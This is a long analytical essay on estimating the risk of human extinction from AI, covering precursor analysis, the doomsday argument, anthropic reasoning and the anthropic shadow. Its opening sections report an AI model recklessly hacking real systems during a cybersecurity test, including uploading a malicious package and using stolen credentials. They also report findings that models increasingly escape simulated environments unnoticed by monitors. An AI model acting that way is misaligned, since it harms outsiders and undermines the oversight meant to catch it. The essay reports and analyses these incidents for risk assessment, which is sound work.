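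In all four incidents, the model was taking a test in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

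Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mostly on operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

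The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident. Agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. The model was again Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

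Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down. On 2 December, AISI warned more broadly in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

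A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take the same student about six minutes. In another test, models tried to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

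These findings are strong evidence against the claim that present AI systems reliably stay within the limits people set for them. They also show that a developer can miss serious misbehaviour before releasing a model, since Anthropic's tests gave no warning of it. They do not show how often such misbehaviour happens. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found seven runs in total, or about one in 69 million. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Each figure is correct for its own reference class, so even someone with complete records would have to choose which class to use. Anthropic warned, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic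 said Claude hacked three companies*, that the first three incidents were isolated and were not a controlled comparison.

### Estimating accidents from near misses

Safety engineers have a method for estimating the frequency of accidents that have rarely or never happened. It is called precursor analysis, and it uses near misses:

accidents per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes an accident

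Beard and colleagues illustrate the benefit of counting near misses with an asteroid strike that has a probability of 0.004 a year. There is a 67% chance that a century will pass without a strike, and someone who counted only strikes would then estimate the risk as zero. But suppose astronomers saw 40 asteroids of that size come within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre during that century. The Earth fills a hundredth of that area, so if we ignore gravity, we should expect 0.4 strikes a century, or 0.004 a year, which matches the true probability.

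The calculation works because geometry gives the chance that a near miss becomes a strike. For AI, we would need the chance that an incident like Anthropic's grows into a catastrophe. Suppose there are four such incidents a year and three remaining barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. If the barriers fail independently, we should expect 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 catastrophes a year. If they always fail together, we should expect 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. We can't tell from a record of hacked databases which figure is closer to the truth.

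Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the remaining steps to extinction: the harm would have to spread across the world, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and the survivors would have to be unable to adapt or recover. They stress that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others, and they decline to give a probability of extinction.

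Precursor analysis also assumes that the future will resemble the period in which the near misses happened. Beard and colleagues give examples of how this assumption can make an estimate too high or too low. Laboratories have become safer, so old accidents may exaggerate the present danger, while air travel and crowded cities may make pandemics more likely than they were in the past.

AI systems and their safeguards can change within months. In Anthropic's simulation, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. After its own incident, the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. These changes should make a repeat less likely, so the old rate no longer applies. But models are also becoming more capable and harder to monitor, which could make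 any incidents that still happen more dangerous.

The count of near misses is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Its new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. If monitoring gets harder, recorded incidents could fall while actual incidents rise.

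Deaths are as poor a guide as near misses, though they are easier to count. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear. Freitas-Groff got the 0.07% in the first table by a similar extrapolation from serious AI incidents, but called the extrapolation a poor fit.

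Precursor analysis is more useful for deciding what to fix than for estimating a probability. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A developer can act on that finding without knowing the chance of extinction.

### What is left without a number

A defender of the astrobiological approach can accept most of this criticism, because a way of framing a problem may be useful even if it yields no probability. After ten harmless inventions, someone with the first prior in the table of imaginary records still puts the risk above 8%. Someone with the third prior puts it below 0.1% and thinks the inventions have shown this, but nearly all of that confidence came from the prior. Astrobiologists are used to checking for this, and pointing it out can correct complacency without providing another estimate of the risk.

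Bailey's advice to intelligence agencies can be read modestly, as a reminder to consider a danger absent from the historical record. But it should also make anyone who is confident on thin evidence less sure, including people certain of disaster. The phrase "Great Filter" may instead strengthen their certainty, because it tends to suggest a late filter.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished evidence that a claim is false from reasons to doubt the evidence for it. Šekrst observes that most criticism in astrobiology is of the second kind. In 2020, for example, astronomers reported phosphine, a gas that some microbes on Earth produce, in the atmosphere of Venus. Critics replied that the signal might have come from sulphur dioxide. This objection cast doubt on the evidence for life without showing that Venus was lifeless. Similarly, the sceptical case about AI gives strong reasons to distrust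 estimates of the risk, but it does not show that the risk is low.

Astrobiologists have also developed ways to report weak evidence without overstating it. In 2021, NASA scientists proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale, which has seven levels. A claim starts at the lowest level when researchers detect a possible sign of life. For the claim to move up, they must rule out contamination, show that life could produce the signal in that environment, and rule out the known non-biological explanations. The highest levels require independent evidence and further observations. A meteorite from Mars shows why the middle levels matter. In 1996, scientists reported what looked like fossil microbes in it, but it turned out that contamination on Earth and ordinary mineral processes could explain every feature.

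A similar scale for AI could separate claims that people often treat as one. The claim that Mythos 5 would recklessly harm outsiders to complete a task would rank fairly high. Anthropic observed the behaviour, tested the innocent explanation that the model believed it was in a simulation, and reproduced similar behaviour in new tests. The evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. The claim that a later system will wipe out humanity would remain near the bottom, because nobody has observed most of the steps it requires. A scale might also have prevented Anthropic's early mistake by showing in July that the innocent explanation was untested.

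Such a scale can also make people too cautious about accepting a claim. Šekrst emphasises that astrobiologists worry as much about failing to detect life that exists as about false alarms. The Viking landers' tests of Martian soil in 1976 may have been the only chance to study it before later missions risked contaminating it. A government that waited for a claim about AI to reach the highest level might be too late to act.

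Some astrobiologists want to replace stepwise scales with explicit probabilities, partly because a level on a scale does not show how likely a claim is to be true. A government dividing its money between AI and pandemics would object for the same reason. Beard and colleagues point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's compromise, which uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how much confidence the evidence deserves. An assessor could then call extinction from AI unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement, and so warn governments that new evidence might change it greatly.

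## Whether our place among all observers foretells an early end

The doomsday argument uses a single observation, roughly how many people were born before you, to calculate a probability that humanity will die out early. It uses no evidence about technology. Bailey presents it as a case of anthropic bias, alongside the anthropic shadow (past catastrophes that nobody could discover because they would have left no observers).

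In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) traces the history of the doomsday argument. Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published the first clear version in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott independently published another in 1993.

### Your number in the line

Bostrom explains the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, then draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing it was one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the large one, so the odds are 100,000 to 1 that you chose the small urn.

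Now imagine everyone who will ever live standing in a line in order of birth. Your number is about 60 billion. Bailey compares two futures. In one, a catastrophe limits the total to 100 billion people. In the other, humanity settles space and the total reaches about 10¹⁸. Bailey gives the two futures equal prior probabilities and calculates:

P(expansion | your number) = (0.0006 × 0.5) / (0.0006 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.000999

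The 0.6 is 60 billion divided by 100 billion. The 0.0006 should be 60 billion divided by 10¹⁸, but Bailey divided by 10¹⁴. The correct fraction is 6 × 10⁻⁸, which makes the probability of expansion about 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, instead of one in a thousand. (Strictly, these fractions give the chance of being among the first 60 billion people. The chance of having one exact number is 1/N, where N is the total, but the ratio between the two futures is the same.)

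Bailey also concludes more generally that fewer people will probably be born after us than were born before us. This conclusion comes from considering only two futures, one of which leaves room for just 40 billion more births. In Gott's version, you are equally likely to be anywhere in the line of human births, so there are even odds that more people will be born than have been born already. There is also a 95% chance that you are not in the first 2.5% or the last 2.5% of the line. In that case, the number of people still to come is between 1/39 of the number so far and 39 times that number, or between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion.

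Gott applied the same rule to the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969 and stood for another twenty. Bostrom objects that the rule ignores everything else we know. For example, someone who has planned to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not estimate its future from its age. Leslie avoided this mistake by starting from a prior based on the ordinary evidence. In Bostrom's example of Leslie's method, you start with a 5% chance that 200 billion people will ever live and a 95% chance that 200 trillion will. Your birth number is 1,000 times as probable under the smaller total, so the odds in favor of that total become 50 to 0.95, or a chance of about 98%.

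An early end in this sense could still be centuries away. At about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach Bailey's smaller total in roughly 300 years.

### Whether you are a random human

The argument depends on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all actual observers in your reference class. Many people object that they were not drawn from an urn and that they know far more about themselves than their birth number. Bostrom replies that SSA only specifies what probability to give your birth number under each hypothesis, which doesn't require a physical lottery. Other knowledge about yourself makes no difference unless it bears on the total number of observers. Similarly, if you drew ball number 7 from an urn, its number would still be evidence of how many balls the urn held, however closely you examined the ball.

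The reference class is a more serious problem. Bailey acknowledges it and suggests that Bostrom's refinement, the strong self-sampling assumption, can reduce the bias. Under this assumption, you reason as if your present moment of experience were chosen at random from all such moments in the class. On its own, that only changes the unit from people to moments, and a vast future would still contain a vast number of moments.

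Bostrom believes that the doomsday argument fails, but his reply also requires letting observers at different times use different reference classes. If your class contains only the people born so far, your birth rank has a probability of one in 60 billion whether humanity dies out soon or fills the Galaxy, so learning it does not change the odds of either outcome. This reply works only if there is an independent reason to leave future people out of the class.

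### How counting observers cancels the argument

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers, offers another way to avoid the conclusion that the end will come early. A future with ten million times as many people has ten million times as many places that you might have occupied, so SIA gives it ten million times the weight. The table applies this to Bailey's two futures.

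| | 100 billion people | 10¹⁸ people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 | 1 |
| SIA weight | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Chance of your birth number | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Product of the three | 1 | 1 |

The odds return to their starting values, whatever the totals and the priors are. According to Bostrom, Dennis Dieks used an idea of this kind against the doomsday argument in 1992, and Kopf and colleagues showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact.

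The fact that SIA cancels an unwelcome conclusion is a poor reason to accept it, but SIA has other support. Barlow (2025) analyses the Sleeping Beauty problem in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*. Experimenters put a volunteer to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she does not know which day it is.

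SSA-type reasoning gives her a probability of 1/2 for heads, 1/4 for tails and Monday, and 1/4 for tails and Tuesday. If the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, the probability of heads rises to 2/3. But they could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin, so she would be giving a probability of 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. SIA-type reasoning gives each of the three cases 1/3, and the probability of heads correctly becomes 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday.

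Barlow proves that, under mild technical conditions, only SIA-type reasoning satisfies two plausible principles. One is that the volunteer should think herself equally likely to be in any of the awakenings that take place. The other is that she should agree with an outside observer about the coin once they have shared all their information.

The doomsday argument has the same difficulty. Suppose a fair coin, to be tossed next century, will decide between Bailey's two futures. With the corrected totals, the argument gives expansion a chance of only one in ten million, which implies that we should already be almost certain how the coin will land. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. Bostrom would disagree, because his flexible reference class is meant to avoid both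 the doomsday argument and those conclusions.

Bostrom rejects SIA because of what it implies when we do not know our birth number. In his story of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true. Nothing cancels this preference, since no one knows their birth number among all the observers in the universe, including any aliens. SIA would even make us certain that the universe is infinite if we gave that any chance.

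Barlow considers the problem with the untossed coin more immediate and fundamental than this one. Each rule has a consequence that most people find hard to believe, so a forecast of human extinction that depends on choosing between the rules is weakly supported.

### Why SIA predicts a late filter

SIA also brings back a pessimistic forecast through a different argument. In *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (2010), Katja Grace imagines three planets and three stages of development, with us at the second stage. Exactly one planet reaches the last stage, but the filter that stops the other two could be in any of three places.

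| Position of the filter | Planets that reach the early stage | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that reach the last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the early stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

If the three positions are equally likely at first, SIA weights them 3 : 5 : 7 by their totals. Multiplying these weights by the probability of our being at the middle stage (1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 respectively) gives 1 : 1 : 3, which raises the chance of a late filter from 1/3 to 3/5. With a realistic number of planets, the last weight would be enormous.

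The earlier budget for 10¹⁰ planets illustrates how enormous the effect is. Someone 90% sure that the past steps were hard kept a 45% chance of an easy future despite the silence. An easy past (p_past = 10⁻²) produces 100 million civilisations at our stage, while a hard past (10⁻¹⁰) produces about one. Applying SIA therefore cuts the chance of an easy future from 45% to about one in 11 million. Even someone who initially gave an easy past only one chance in a million would end up with about a 1% chance of an easy future.

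The rule that produces this result also cancels the doomsday argument. Grace explains how it can do both in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. We know roughly how many humans came before us, so adding people to the distant future does not add anyone who might be you. We do not know how many other civilisations have reached our stage, so if the past steps were easier, there would be many more people who might be you.

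Hanson accepted the argument in a post titled *Very Bad News*. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* extends it, arguing that SIA favours universes in which life spreads from star to star, because they have more inhabited planets. If so, either the filter would lie ahead of us, with a high risk of man-made extinction, or many civilisations would be hiding nearby.

Grace later argued, in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, that rejecting SIA does not remove the pessimism. SSA also favours a late filter if the reference class includes the people who would live after it, because a filter that prevents them from existing makes our position more typical. This is essentially the doomsday argument. If the class stops at the present, SSA does not favour a late filter, so whether the two rules agree depends on the reference class, which SSA does not specify.

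### What a survey of the sky could change

Grace's argument doesn't include when the planets formed or when life arose on them. *SIA won't doom you*, an early reply, objects that every argument about the filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old our galaxy is. An empty sky would be much weaker evidence of a filter if the first civilisations had only just had time to appear.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, include time in their model. Civilisations reach our stage at random places at an average rate γ. A fraction q of them go on to expand from galaxy to galaxy at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. By now, the number of civilisations that have arisen in empty space and see what we see is proportional to

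γ × e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on when suitable planets formed and on how the universe has expanded. The exponential is the share of space that no expanding civilisation has yet reached. SIA favours values that make this number large. Olson and Ord assume that γ is equally likely to have any order of magnitude over a very wide range. Once they average over it, s drops out and the result is simple. The prior for q is divided by q and the prior for v is divided by v³, and both are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

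Suppose the chance, q, that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand is initially equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%. Dividing each figure's probability by q makes the lower figure 100 times as likely as the higher one, so its probability rises to 99%. The effect on speed is stronger. If the fastest practical expansion speed is initially equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light, the slower speed becomes 99.9% probable, because slow expansion leaves far more room for civilisations like ours to arise.

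A survey of distant galaxies that found no expanding civilisations would partly reverse the shift towards lower values of v, the expansion speed. If these civilisations expanded slowly, we should see many of them before they reached us, so finding none would count against low speeds. In the example, finding none with a survey able to detect half of them would lower the probability of the slower speed from 99.9% to 63%, and finding none with a perfect survey would return it to 50%.

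But the survey would not change q, because, as in Hanson's budget, finding nothing does not show which steps are hard. The estimate of q would recover only if humanity itself began to expand, and Olson and Ord point out that this evidence would come too late to guide us. They offer an indirect test. If travel close to the speed of light turns out to be practical, SIA's prediction about speed will have been bad, and we should also distrust what it implies about survival.

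Even if we accept SIA, it may not support a late filter. Xu points out in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could run computer simulations containing far more people in our apparent position than could ever live on young planets. If simulating people is possible, SIA strongly favours the view that we are among them and that some civilisation did expand. SIA then provides little evidence about how often unsimulated civilisations fail. Assuming that we are not in a simulation restores Grace's conclusion, but it requires setting aside the hypothesis that SIA most favours.

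### Conditioning on everything you know

Brewer and colleagues try to avoid choosing between SSA and SIA by applying ordinary probability theory to all the evidence that a person has. They call their method full indexical conditioning. It imagines a reasoner, Alice, and defines her by every detail of her memories and circumstances. Her evidence is that someone with exactly those details exists, and that she is the one whose evidence we are considering out of everyone's. The likelihood is therefore

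P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is the one selected, given that she exists)

In the doomsday problem, Alice's details include her birth number k, which Brewer and colleagues put at about 50 billion. If at least k people ever live, someone has that number, and there is a tiny chance ε that this person matches Alice in every other respect. The chance of selecting her from all N people who ever live is 1/N. So the likelihood is ε/N when N is at least k, and zero otherwise. Since ε is the same for every N, it doesn't affect how values of N compare, which leaves the same factor of 1/N that SSA gives.

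The SIA weight does not appear, because only one place in the line has Alice's number, however long the line is. If the definition left out her number, she could occupy any of N places, but her number would then be a separate fact with probability 1/N, and the factors of N and 1/N would cancel. The method therefore upholds the doomsday argument.

Brewer and colleagues describe the effect as only a mild penalty on very large populations. That is fair when comparing 100 billion people with 200 billion, where the factor is two, but for Bailey's two futures the factor is ten million, and few people have a prior strong enough to outweigh it.

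They treat the choice of reference class as a matter of how one sets up the problem. Alice can do one doomsday calculation for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus *Homo*, each with its own total. The two are consistent because her share of the genus is her share of the species multiplied by the species' share of the genus. Her birth number is higher in the larger group, so the forecast for that group is more optimistic. But the class must be at least as large as the group in question, or the method gives wrong answers. This would rule out excluding future people from the class when estimating how many of them there will be, which is the choice that would let Bostrom avoid the doomsday conclusion.

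The statistician Radford Neal rejects the 1/N factor. His method uses the fact that someone with exactly Alice's memories exists, but not the step that selects her, so he infers from her birth number only that N is at least k. One of his objections is that the last person alive after a disaster could count backwards from the end and infer that few people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference but reply that such a person would have plenty of other evidence about the past. They add that any statistical method will mislead the few people whose data are unusual. Their first reply is less reassuring for us, because we have so little other evidence about how many people will live in the future.

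Neal's method has a drawback in astrobiology, where it behaves like SIA. If Alice begins with a prior that spreads her belief evenly over orders of magnitude, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that more than one suitable planet in a thousand has life. When Brewer and colleagues add the selection step, this conclusion no longer follows, and only the weak limit described earlier remains. Grace's argument for a late filter also loses its main support, because it relied on giving extra weight to universes with many civilisations at our stage.

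The method gives similarly modest results about where life is. We live near a star like the Sun, although small red stars are much more common. The probability of finding ourselves near a Sun-like star is the share of all observers who live near one. If we start by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, our location raises the probability that most observers live near Sun-like stars from 50% to 75%. This is weak evidence against a universe in which nearly everyone lives near red stars. Because the calculation counts individual observers, Sun-like stars could have more of them through larger populations rather than more civilisations.

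### What the argument adds about AI

Even if the doomsday argument works, it does not identify what will end humanity. Suppose that before considering your birth number, you give a 2% chance to AI ending humanity after 100 billion people have been born, a 1% chance to something else ending it at that point, and a 97% chance to a future in which the total reaches 10¹⁸. Afterwards, the chance is about 67% for AI and about 33% for the other causes. Both have grown by the same factor, so AI is still twice as likely as the other causes, and that ratio came entirely from your prior.

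The argument slightly favours dangers that strike early, which may include AI. About 4 billion people will be born in the next thirty years, so if extinction came at the end of that period, about 64 billion people would ever have been born. The argument raises the odds of this, relative to extinction at 100 billion, by a factor of about 1.6. That adjustment is tiny compared with the disagreement among experts about the risk.

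Olson and Ord show that if civilisations must pass several independent tests before they expand, SIA applies the same rule to each test that every civilisation faces. It divides the prior probability of each possible pass rate by that rate, which lowers our estimate most where we are least certain. If the chance of surviving AI is either 10% or 90%, with even odds, the average falls from 50% to 18%. If the chance of surviving nuclear war is either 85% or 95%, again with even odds, the average stays close to 90%. Someone who accepts SIA therefore has a reason to worry more about AI, but only because its danger is so poorly understood. The argument does not cover an AI that destroys its makers and then expands, since Olson and Ord would count that as expansion, much as Grace argued that such an AI is not a filter.

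Leslie hoped that the doomsday argument would persuade people to reduce the dangers, but its arithmetic gives them little encouragement to do so. In the example with a 5% prior, halving the danger to 2.5% would only lower the final chance of an early end from 98% to 96%. With Bailey's totals, the prior chance of an early end would have to fall to about one in ten million before expansion became as likely as not. A government would do better to judge precautions by how much they reduce the danger as estimated from ordinary evidence.

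In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen examines a version of the doomsday argument that uses importance instead of birth order. Few people can be among the most important who will ever live, yet our era looks like a turning point, which would put us among them. This would be less surprising if humanity had little future left. The reasoning applies especially to people who think AI makes this the decisive century, though they could also respond by doubting that the century is so decisive.

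The total number of human births could also be low even if the outcome is good. Bostrom notes that if the population fell sharply or people lived much longer, humanity could last for millions of years without many more births.

Finally, the forecast depends on whether machines count as observers. If the reference class contains only humans, an AI that replaced us would bring about the early end that the doomsday argument predicts. If it also contains conscious machines, the argument lowers the probability of a takeover that leads to a vast population of them, for the same reason that it lowers the probability of human expansion.

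## Whether our survival hides the danger

Bailey's other example of anthropic bias, the anthropic shadow, concerns the past. Geologists use the traces of large asteroid strikes and huge volcanic eruptions to estimate how often these events happen, but they cannot find traces of a disaster that left nobody to look for them.

### How survivors come to see too few disasters

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, sets out the problem with a simple model. During some period of the past, a catastrophe happens with probability P. If it happens, there will still be intelligent observers today with probability Q. If it doesn't happen, there will certainly be observers. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that observers have the catastrophe in their past:

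probability of catastrophe, given observers = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happens and observers exist anyway. The denominator is that chance plus 1 − P, the chance that the catastrophe never happens.

Ćirković's example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which by one disputed account left only about 1,000 people alive. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and a species like ours has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets with such a species, 500 have an eruption, and the species survives on 50 of those and on the 500 planets without one. If the inhabitants of all 550 planets pooled their geological records, they would find an eruption on 50, or about 9%. They would therefore underestimate the 50% chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

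Ćirković calls this factor the overconfidence parameter. It equals (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Factor if P = 0.5 | Factor if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99 |

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If nobody can survive a certain kind of disaster, every observer will have a past without one, however common such disasters are.

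*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) lists three conditions for our survival to bias estimates of a hazard's frequency. The hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and scientists estimate that frequency mainly from evidence on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares meet these conditions to varying degrees. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the bias. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and the Moon keeps its craters far longer than Earth does. But present methods cannot precisely date many lunar craters, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

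Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence at all for disasters that nobody could survive. They therefore reject the argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and the Moon with greater energy for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, likewise warn that observers can only find that their own species has survived.

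Bailey uses the formula to support the claim that survivors underestimate such dangers. For asteroids, Bailey suggests modelling the frequency of impacts without using evidence of past ones. But Bailey counts our survival so far as a reason to doubt that nuclear weapons are the filter. Any reason to disregard our survival when judging the risk from asteroids should also apply to nuclear war.

### Thomas's case that survival is evidence

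In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that we can take the historical record at face value. Thomas accepts that where disasters are frequent, survivors will tend to have had an unusually calm past. But our long survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

The main example is a planet where one person lives in each generation. Before each generation, a volcano erupts with unknown probability P, and life survives each eruption with known probability Q. Jack lives after many generations and finds from the rocks that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far. Ćirković and colleagues seem to imply that P is probably well above f. Thomas argues that Jack should conclude that P is close to f.

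The shadow seems plausible partly because it resembles a familiar kind of biased sample. If Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, she will catch only fish longer than six inches, so she learns little about how many small fish the pond contains. But suppose she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in this pond. The large holes are then evidence that there are no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. So she has to ask both whether she could have observed something different and whether the thing that limited her observations is itself evidence.

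Thomas makes the same point with a study of diet. If David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Jack's planet could resemble either group, so Thomas starts with a simpler situation and works towards Jack's in small steps.

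Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads. If a fraction f of the tosses are heads, he should conclude that the chance is about f. Now suppose that his dog has a known probability of barking each time the coin lands heads, but it doesn't bark during these tosses. His estimate should stay the same, because the chance of silence after a given number of heads doesn't depend on the coin's bias. If the dog stays quiet after 10% of heads, for example, the chance of hearing no bark after two heads is 1%. Heads correspond to eruptions and a bark to a fatal eruption.

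Next, Thomas imagines Jill, who studies Earth's eruptions from Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. She is in the same position as Jacob, except that a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, reduces the number of people who will ever live. Thomas argues that this difference should not affect her estimate, so she too should conclude that P is about f.

The last step is to show that Jack should agree with Jill, even though she would still have existed if an eruption had ended life on Earth and he would not. They can share everything they know about the eruptions, Q and each other's existence. Jack can then add only that he is Jack and not Jill, which is no more probable if eruptions are common than if they are rare.

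### Two eruptions in 22 generations

The cancellation is easier to see with numbers. Suppose Q is 0.1 and Jack's planet has had two eruptions in 22 generations, an observed rate of about 0.09. If we apply the factor of 5.5, the true rate should be 0.5. The table compares these two values of P.

| | P = 0.5 | P = 0.09 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives 22 generations | 2 in a million | 0.15 | 79,000 to 1 for P = 0.09 |
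| Chance of exactly two eruptions, if life survives | 0.28 | 0.019 | 15 to 1 for P = 0.5 |
| Chance of survival with exactly two eruptions | 6 in 10 million | 0.0028 | 5,200 to 1 for P = 0.09 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. At an eruption rate of P = 0.5, the few surviving planets have had eruptions in about an eleventh of their generations, which matches what Jack found. Someone who took Jack's survival for granted would therefore favour P = 0.5. But surviving so long at that rate would have been extraordinarily lucky, and the first row outweighs the second. Thomas calls taking survival for granted in this way base-rate neglect, like that of a doctor who relies on a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

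The full likelihood, which is the chance of everything Jack has observed, is

231 × P² × (1 − P)²⁰ × Q²

where 231 is the number of ways to place two eruptions in 22 generations. Q² is the same for every value of P, so it has no effect on the comparison. The rest is the formula for two heads in 22 tosses of a coin, and it is highest when P is 2/22.

Ćirković and colleagues extend their own model to a series of possible disasters, and the extension supports Thomas. They give the chance that observers exist and have k disasters in their past, out of N occasions when one could have happened. If α is the chance of a disaster on each occasion and β is the chance that it is fatal, the parts of their formula that depend on these are

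α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

For any β, this is highest when α equals the observed rate, k/N. In their example with two disasters on four occasions, the best estimate of α is one half, with no upward correction. The factor of 5.5 came from a different calculation, which used a known P to predict what survivors will find. Jack has to do the reverse and infer P from what he found.

Even if Jack takes the record at face value, he is still quite uncertain about P. If he began by treating all values of P as equally likely, he should now think there is a 95% chance that P is between about 3% and 28%. The range is wide because the record is short, and it would be the same for a coin of unknown bias that landed heads twice in 22 tosses. Jack is also in danger. If P is 9% and an eruption has a 90% chance of being fatal, life on his planet has about an 8% chance of ending before the next generation.

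The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal. Jack will then find no eruptions in his past, and after many generations he should conclude that P is close to zero. P is probably still a little above zero, as is the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. Thomas makes a similar criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate of cosmic dangers and of the 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk that Bailey cites.

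### What the reply assumes about observers

Thomas assumes that if Jill knows the chance of an eruption is p, she should assign it probability p, even if the eruption would affect how many people ever live. Some philosophers would dispute this. The difficulty arises if we imagine her before she knows who she is, because learning that she is Jill would then raise the probability she assigns to outcomes with fewer people, as in the doomsday argument. She can match her belief to the known chance before she learns who she is or afterwards, but generally not both.

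Thomas thinks she should match it afterwards, because everyone always has some idea of who they are. Otherwise we could not interpret an ordinary coin toss without first working out how it might affect the size of the future population. This choice is reasonable, but it amounts to rejecting SSA as the doomsday argument uses it. The last step, from Jill to Jack, also assumes that being Jack and being Jill are equally probable at every value of P.

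Replies to *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post about the paper with the same title, tested how much depends on these assumptions. One commenter, Trammell, supposed that the risk of extinction between two periods is either 50% or 10%, with even odds, and that one person lives in each period. A person who finds themselves in the second period should lower the probability they give the higher risk from 50% to 36%. SSA, SIA and ordinary Bayesian reasoning that ignores observers all give this answer.

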